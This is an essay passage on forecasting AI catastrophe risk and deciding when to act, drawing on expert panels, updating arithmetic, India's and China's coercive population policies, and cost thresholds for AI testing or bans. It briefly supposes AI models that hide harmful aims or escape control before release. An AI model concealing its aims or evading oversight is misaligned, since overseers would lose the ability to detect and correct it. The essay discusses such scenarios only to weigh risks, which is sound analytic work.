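The study by Tetlock and colleagues of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 is a better test of whether a short-range advantage lasts, because it scored the same people's forecasts at 5, 10 and 25 years. Accuracy fell more slowly on nuclear weapons, where specialists had an advantage, than on borders, where they had none. This suggests that a good short-range record is a reason to trust someone's longer-range forecasts on the same subject. By that reasoning, the AI experts' record should be some reason to trust their forecasts of what AI can do in 2035.

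Tetlock and colleagues looked only at outcomes that changed in 5 to 25 per cent of cases over 25 years, which excludes anything as rare as human extinction. They also admit they used a flawed probability scale and gave the forecasters little time to think.

Even the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons depended partly on which events happened to occur. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if events that nearly happened, or that some people had feared, had occurred. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

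The study also describes a way to check a long-range forecast without waiting for the outcome. If an event has the same probability f of happening each year, its probability over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war means a 63.4 per cent risk over a century. Some people mistakenly add the yearly risks and get 100 per cent, while others average them and get 1 per cent. Anyone who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 per cent both within ten years and within a hundred must believe that the danger disappears after the first decade. They may have a good reason for this belief, but they should be able to explain it.

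### What the expert panel now expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, is the best source on how forecasters are changing their minds. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years, sometimes repeating an earlier question.

In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed more than the averages did, with 15 per cent of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11 per cent lowering theirs by more than a point.

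The superforecasters now expect progress to be about as fast as the experts do. Both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent) rather than 50 per cent.

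Both groups may still be updating too slowly. The panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of a new Anthropic model.

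According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human forecasters, and the AI systems that now match them on ordinary questions, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction should correct for it in their next forecast instead of waiting for another miss.

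The panel's estimates of the danger depend heavily on speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

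Slow progress here means AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Under rapid progress, these figures imply a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and about 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. The median in each cell may come from a different expert, so perhaps nobody on the panel believes exactly this combination.

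This doesn't mean that speeding up AI would itself multiply the danger by five. Alexander uses elections to illustrate why. If a bad economy helps one party win and then continues, the economy will be worse after that party's victories even if its policies do no harm. Likewise, rapid AI progress may be more likely in a world where companies are racing and governments have not intervened, and that world might be dangerous even if progress were slow.

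Forecasters also expect more good from rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. News that AI is advancing quickly should therefore raise the expected benefits as well as the expected harm.

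### When progress is fast but the danger is no clearer

Many people become more worried about AI whenever a better model appears. They can better judge how much more to worry by again splitting the estimate into the chance that someone builds powerful AI and the chance of disaster once it exists.

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that someone will build powerful AI by 2040, and a 10 per cent chance that it would lead to disaster if built. Her estimate of the overall risk is then 4 per cent, leaving aside disasters that weaker AI might cause. Suppose also that by the end of 2028, AI systems are completing software projects that would take skilled engineers several weeks, and Maria raises her estimate of the chance of powerful AI by 2040 to 60 per cent.

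The new systems are more capable, but nothing about them shows whether a powerful AI would have harmful aims or escape control. The second part therefore stays at 10 per cent, and Maria's overall estimate rises from 4 to 6 per cent. If she also raised the second part to 15 per cent because the news was alarming, her overall estimate would be 9 per cent, half again as high, with no evidence for the difference. Even if she became certain that powerful AI was coming, capability results alone could not take her estimate above 10 per cent.

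The speed of progress can be a separate reason to change the second part. Members of the expert panel argued that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Maria could accept this and raise her 10 per cent, but she should give that reason and ask whether safety work has fallen behind. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, by contrast, mainly compared the pace of progress with the scenario's, so it bears mostly on the first part.

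### Why the average change must be zero

Maria's original estimate of 4 per cent should already have allowed for the possibility of fast progress. Suppose she initially thought fast and slow progress equally likely. Fast progress would raise her estimate to 6 per cent. Slow progress would lower her estimate of the chance of powerful AI to 20 per cent, and her overall estimate to 2 per cent. The average of 6 and 2 is 4, her original estimate. If she had expected to end up at 6 per cent either way, she should have started there.

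A coherent forecaster's present estimate is always the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to reach each one. This rule still lets a forecaster guess which way an estimate will probably move, though people sometimes think it doesn't. Suppose Maria's estimate is 4 per cent and she thinks fast progress is 80 per cent likely. Because fast progress wouldn't surprise her much, it might raise her estimate only to 4.5 per cent, while slow progress would lower it to 2 per cent. She would expect her estimate to rise, but the likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out, since 80 per cent of 4.5 plus 20 per cent of 2 is 4.

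The rule also means that the chance of new evidence multiplying an estimate by ten can't be more than one in ten. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, but would raise that to 5 per cent if leading scientific academies endorsed the warning. They must think there is at most a 2 per cent chance of that endorsement. If they think it is more likely than that, their estimate of 0.1 per cent is already too low.

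The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65 per cent chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures implied that the danger would be only about 8 per cent once such AI existed. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science and strategy, he realised he would be much more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate, although he had seen little new evidence to justify so large a change.

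Anyone can run the same test by imagining that the expected systems have arrived and asking what estimate they would then give. The imagined reaction may be wrong, just as a nervous flyer becomes more afraid on boarding although the plane is no more dangerous. The test also applies to pessimists, since someone who is 99 per cent sure of disaster must think it very unlikely that they will ever see good reason for hope.

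If Maria discovers that her 4 per cent figure came from a mistake, she should correct it at once, however large the change, rather than defend it for the sake of coherence. But she should not present the correction as a response to the latest model.

### A list of observations, written in advance

Forecasters can avoid most of these mistakes by listing, before the results arrive, which observations would change their estimate and by how much. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments do something similar. For example, they suggest that officials revise their longer timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Both are good reasons to revise the chance of powerful AI, but a list also needs observations about the danger it would pose.

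Maria's list for the end of 2028 might look like this:

| Observation | Chance of seeing it | Overall estimate if she sees it | Overall estimate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects that take engineers several weeks | 50% | 6% | 2% |
| Investigators find a harmful hidden aim in a released model that its developer's tests had missed | 20% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Outside teams detect deliberately planted harmful aims more reliably in each new generation of models | 40% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
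| A cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people | 15% | 4% | 4% |

In every row, the two possible estimates average to 4 per cent when Maria weights them by their probabilities. Writing down both columns makes her notice that finding nothing is also evidence. If the discovery of a hidden aim in a released model would raise her estimate to 7.2 per cent, then her estimate must fall somewhat if investigators look for one and don't find it.

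The results in the second and third rows would change the estimated chance of disaster if powerful AI exists. Finding the hidden aim would raise it from 10 to 18 per cent (a likelihood ratio of about 2). Steadily better detection would lower it from 10 to 7 per cent, a fairly small drop because researchers planted the aims being detected.

Maria can also combine the rows. If AI completes the long projects and detection keeps improving, she multiplies 60 per cent by 7 per cent and gets 4.2 per cent, almost exactly her original estimate. This assumes that the two results affect separate parts of the estimate. If the detection tools improved only because the models did, she would have to work out the combined case on its own.

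The cyberattack is on the list because it would produce alarming headlines. It resembles an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's notes on a later study. In that example, an imaginary participant called Eve keeps her estimate at 3 per cent whether or not such an attack happens. Another forecaster might reasonably think the attack would be evidence of how well governments can control AI.

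That later study shows how hard it is to find observations that would settle the dispute soon. In it, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow that gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, so both groups could reason consistently and still be far apart once they knew the answers.

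A private list is also easy to forget. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate their lists with each other, stake their reputations on them, and let others record who changes their estimate when the results come in. Such an agreement in 1968 would have made it harder for Ehrlich to refuse to revise his theory later.

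## Deciding whether to act on a disputed probability

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can know whether these forecasts are right. The debate over resource scarcity raised the same problem, and writers on both sides avoided putting a number on the danger.

### Ehrlich's wager and Simon's trend

Ehrlich ended *The Population Bomb* with a chapter called "What if I'm wrong?". He thought he was highly unlikely to be wrong, but offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is safe because a mistaken believer loses nothing. He wrote that if he was right, "we will save the world", and if he was wrong, "people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier".

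He also argued that the policy would be easy to reverse. Suppose governments brought the population down to two billion by 2050, and a year later someone invented a machine that made unlimited food. People could then have more children.

If acting has no downside, any chance of famine justifies it. But Ehrlich knew his programme had downsides. He had already compared population growth to a cancer and warned that removing it would demand "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions". When an Indian minister suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to do it and offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause". He also supported ending food aid to India, which could have killed people even if his forecast was wrong.

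Simon reasoned from averages. In the 1990s he forecast that material life would get better "for most people, in most countries, most of the time, indefinitely". In a friendly review, *The Ultimate Resource 2 by Julian Simon*, Pasour (1998) found the argument persuasive because living standards had tended to rise with population throughout recorded history.

That forecast could come true even in a world that lost a third of its people to a plague every few centuries. A driver with thirty years of safe journeys has good evidence that the next one will be safe, but still has reason to wear a seat belt. *The Resourceful Earth* allowed that "temporary large-scale problems" sometimes arise, but the disasters people fear most would be permanent.

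Simon also wanted governments to do little. In a passage that MasterResource reproduces, he wrote that they should set market rules "as impersonal and as general as possible" and let individuals decide what to produce and consume. He also thought that preventing births meant losing future inventors, a loss that Ehrlich did not count.

### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, promoted mass sterilisation. An official commission under Justice J. C. Shah later collected the sterilisation figures, which appear in *Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs. Doctors sterilised 2.6 million people in the year to March 1976, slightly more than the government's target. The next year they sterilised 8.1 million,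 almost twice the target of 4.3 million. In Delhi the target was 29,000 and the total was 138,517.

Most of the increase in sterilisations came from operations on men, which rose from 1.5 million to 6.2 million, according to Ideas for India. The Luminary reports that doctors sterilised 1.7 million people in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) quotes a worker who was told by officials that he could keep his job only if he agreed to the operation.

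Nobody knows how many of the 10.8 million people sterilised were coerced. A member of parliament asked the ministry in 2025 whether its records distinguished voluntary from forced operations, and the ministry gave no breakdown. The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, about one for every 6,000 operations, and 548 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people.

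Ehrlich's wager fails for these people, because the campaign did not make them better fed or happier. It could hardly have prevented the famines he forecast for the 1970s either, since fewer births in 1977 would have reduced the demand for food very little by 1980. Ehrlich himself had written that even drastic population control measures "need decades to work". In March 1977 voters removed Gandhi's government, and its successors emphasised voluntary methods. Indian women had about five children each in the mid-1970s and now have about two, and most of that fall came after the campaign ended.

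The wager works better for the voluntary parts of Ehrlich's programme, because contraception for people who want it and research into better crops would have been worth paying for whether or not famine was coming.

### Song Jian and the one-child policy

China's government had been limiting births by force for most of a decade when it introduced the one-child policy in 1980. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes the 1970s campaign, which allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. Officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Births per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

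In 1978 the missile scientist Song Jian learned about population models associated with the Club of Rome at a conference in Helsinki. He and his colleagues then calculated that China's ideal population in a hundred years would be 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of what it was then. They concluded that almost every couple would have to stop at one child to reach that target.

Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan also warned that China was on course for 4.26 billion people by 2080. Free Malaysia Today's *The end of China’s one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026) reports that China's leaders decided to implement the one-child policy after hearing this. But the forecast was conditional on women continuing to have three children each, and they were already having fewer before anyone acted on it.

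The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh (2005) argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work and persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only one. The University of California Press's summary of her later book, *Just One Child*, goes further and says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking. The political scientist White (2016), in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context*, agrees that the scientists' models persuaded Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, despite resting on poor data. But she treats the policy as the culmination of a process that began in 1949.

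Other scholars think Greenhalgh exaggerates. Liang Zhongtang, who took part in the 1980 discussions and opposed the policy, believes she puts too much emphasis on Song's group. Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu concluded in 2013 that the idea came from Party leaders and that the scientists supplied evidence for it.

The dates support Greenhalgh's critics. The leadership was considering a one-child limit in 1978, and in June 1979 Chen Yun, one of its most senior members, said the rule should be "only one is allowed". Top officials learned of Song's work in February 1980. He probably sped up the policy and made it stricter, but he didn't originate it. Some of that strictness was temporary, because from 1984 many rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl.

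China's one-child policy did enormous harm. In 1983, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte, 2015) calls many of these procedures "anything but voluntary".

The benefit is much less clear. At least 70 per cent of the fall in births per woman since 1970 came before the policy began, and the rate then fluctuated for most of the 1980s. The government's claim to have prevented 400 million births is based on extending the birth-rate trend from 1950 to 1970, which gives 28 births per 1,000 people in 1998. Whyte, Wang and Cai compare this with the average for 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits, which had fallen to 22 by 1998. Demographers still dispute how much China's birth restrictions achieved as a whole. But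 a study in the 1980s found that China could have met its population target for 2000 with a two-child limit and a minimum marriage age of 25.

### How far the pessimists were responsible

Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* claims that *The Population Bomb* "triggered a wave of repression around the world". That overstates the book's role in India, which had had an official family planning programme since 1952. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* shows that officials there were using coercion before the Emergency. The proposal to sterilise fathers of three, which Ehrlich wanted his government to support, came from an Indian minister.

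Ehrlich is responsible for what he recommended. There is little evidence that India's government acted because of him, but he had told a large American audience that forced sterilisation was justified. Such views made it easier for foreign lenders and donors to approve of India's sterilisation campaign. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited India in November 1976 and praised its efforts.

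By contrast, Meadows and her colleagues did not call for coercion in *The Limits to Growth*, and their scenarios of a stable population assumed two children per family. But there is good evidence that Song drew on work connected with the book, so it did help to justify a policy they had not proposed. The governments of both countries bear the main responsibility. They had their own reasons to want fewer births and the power to punish people who refused.

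### A threshold for acting

Ehrlich left out the cost of acting and Simon gave little weight to the chance of disaster. A decision needs both. The simplest rule is to act when

probability × share of risk removed × loss > cost of acting

The cost includes money, benefits given up and any harm the measure itself does. Dividing the cost by the other two quantities gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile:

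threshold = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a measure would halve its probability. If the measure costs 1, it is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2 per cent. If it costs 5, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Someone who puts the probability at 4 per cent should therefore support the measure at a cost of 1 and oppose it at a cost of 5.

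Under the rule, the Indian campaign was a mistake even on Ehrlich's own forecast. If the campaign cost 1 and removed a thousandth of the risk of famine in the 1970s, the threshold was 1,000 per cent, so even certain famine could not have justified it.

A policy should be compared with the best alternative as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a two-child limit removes 45 per cent of a risk at a cost of 1, and a one-child limit removes 50 per cent at a cost of 5. Compared with doing nothing, the one-child limit is worthwhile if the disputed probability is above 10 per cent. Compared with the two-child limit, it costs an extra 4 to remove another 5 per cent of the risk, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 80 per cent.

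The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses without considering consent, so it could justify forcing surgery on some people if enough others gained a little. Many people would reject forced sterilisation whatever the total. They can still use the rule, but only to choose among measures they already consider acceptable.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on fat tails

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can dominate such a sum, however unlikely they are. Larger losses are usually less probable, and what matters is how quickly the probability falls. In a thin-tailed distribution it falls much faster than the loss grows. In a fat-tailed one it falls slowly:

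| Loss | Thin tail: probability | Adds to expected loss | Fat tail: probability | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.25% | 0.1 |
| Total for every doubling up to 1,024 | | 0.125 | | 1.1 |

An analyst could ignore every loss above 4 with the thin tail and get almost the same total, but with the fat tail the total keeps rising for as long as the analyst adds larger losses.

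Weitzman thought climate change had a fat tail, because scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming. He also assumed people would give up more and more to avoid ever deeper poverty. Under these assumptions the expected loss has no limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He then put an upper limit on the loss, found that the answer depended heavily on where he put it, and warned economists not to trust precise calculations that left out the tail. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change.

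William Nordhaus, who had criticised the forerunner of World3 in 1973, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Its assumptions imply that society would spend almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of extinction, but people do not spend like that to prevent asteroid strikes. The theorem would also apply to many other imaginable disasters, including runaway computer systems, and nobody can spend without limit to prevent them all. In his own climate model, catastrophe required extreme warming, very steeply rising damage and a long failure to respond. He expected people to learn as the world warmed and to cut emissions in time.

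Nordhaus was right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds, because a finite total can depend mostly on outcomes nobody has observed. Nordhaus's hope that people will correct course is also less well founded for AI, because the two sides disagree about whether anyone could recover from the first serious failure.

The size assigned to the loss can determine whether to act before anyone has looked at the evidence. Someone could reasonably raise the loss from extinction from 100 to 10,000 by including all the people who might otherwise live in future. That would lower a 10 per cent threshold for acting to 0.1 per cent without any new evidence about AI. Measures against a catastrophe can have fat tails too, so anyone who counts the worst case only for inaction is repeating Ehrlich's wager. For example, countries might go to war over a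 ban on AI, or delay might leave people without a defence against an engineered disease.

### Three choices about AI

Testing before release means outsiders examine a model before the company may sell it. A ban would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). As that title suggests, critics think the list would cover systems people already use. The remaining choice is to keep relying on companies, courts and existing law.

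| | Testing before release | Ban on superintelligence | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Testers' pay and some weeks' delay for each model | Benefits of more capable AI, and enforcement | None at first; the full loss if catastrophe comes |
| Reversibility | Easy to repeal | Possible to repeal, but the lost years don't come back | Easy to change course until a catastrophe, perhaps impossible afterwards |
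| Who bears it | AI companies, especially small ones, and their customers | Investors and staff, and patients who would have gained from new treatments | Everyone, including people with no say in the matter |
| What delay forgoes | A few weeks' use of each model | Years of medical and economic progress | The chance to act before the danger arrives |

Testing is cheap, but it probably removes only a small share of the risk. Tests led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but they do little to protect against a model that hides its aims or escapes before release.

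A ban could remove much more of the risk if every leading country joined and enforced it than if only the United States did, because companies elsewhere could go on building. The world would give up less under a US-only ban, but the risk would also fall less. The risk could even rise if a less careful company took the lead, and then no probability of catastrophe would justify the ban.

Supporters of a ban can make the same point about reversibility that Ehrlich made about his food machine, since people could still build superintelligence later. A ban is reversible for humanity as a whole, but not for everyone in it. A man whom doctors sterilised in 1976 gained nothing from his country's freedom to increase its population later, and someone who dies during a ban gains nothing from a cure discovered after it. Governments may also keep a measure longer than they promised, as China did when it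 introduced its one-child limit as a temporary measure and enforced it for 35 years. An AI ban should therefore expire on a set date unless legislators vote to extend it.

Some illustrative numbers show how far apart the thresholds could be, again with a loss of 100:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 0.01 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Ban that all leading countries enforce | 5 | 50% | 10% |
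| Ban in the United States alone | 2 | 10% | 20% |

Doing nothing is the best choice only for someone whose estimate is below all three thresholds. But waiting for better evidence can also be sensible if it will still be possible to act later. Spread over ten years, the loss from the international ban is 0.5 a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a risk of about 0.2 per cent a year if AI progress is rapid. Even if every catastrophe in that estimate were a total loss, the expected loss from a year's delay would be only 0.2 per cent × 50 per cent × 100, or 0.1. At Hubinger's estimate of roughly 1 per cent a year, it would be 0.5, the same as the loss from the ban. The case for waiting is weaker if the danger is growing, or if companies will be harder to regulate in a few years.

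### Acting on unreliable numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They considered three ways to support such an estimate. A forecaster can count similar past cases, but human extinction has none. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids using physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. TheAI estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that is both rare and unlike any other. They added that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

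The history of population control supports this last argument. Song's figure of 4.26 billion looked scientific, and the people harmed by the policy had no chance to dispute it.

The usual reply is that inaction also relies on an estimate. If a measure costs 1 per cent of a potential loss and would halve the chance of that loss, a government that rejects it is acting as though the chance were below 2 per cent. Officials may never state or even consider that number, but they would need some reason to believe the chance is so low.

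Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they do recommend action, in the form of measures that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks. This is a good answer for measures with few drawbacks, but it doesn't settle whether to ban superintelligence. Someone who opposes a ban must still think that the danger is too small to justify one, that it wouldn't work, or that it would be too expensive or restrict freedom too much.

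An estimate's unreliability matters most when the threshold for acting falls within the range of serious estimates. Given the numbers above, it hardly matters for testing. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 exceeds the 0.2 per cent threshold, and the only estimate compared here that falls below it is the 0.12 per cent from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study. It matters a great deal for the international ban, because Alexander's estimate of 20 to 33 per cent is well above that threshold, the AI experts' 3 per cent is well below it, and Hubinger's estimate is close to it.

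People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still work on estimating the ban's cost and how much of the risk it would remove. If exempting existing systems halved the ban's cost without weakening it, the threshold would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. If a secret project could evade the ban so easily that it removed only a quarter of the risk, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. Lawyers and inspectors can already study whether the ban could be narrowed in this way and how easily it could be evaded.
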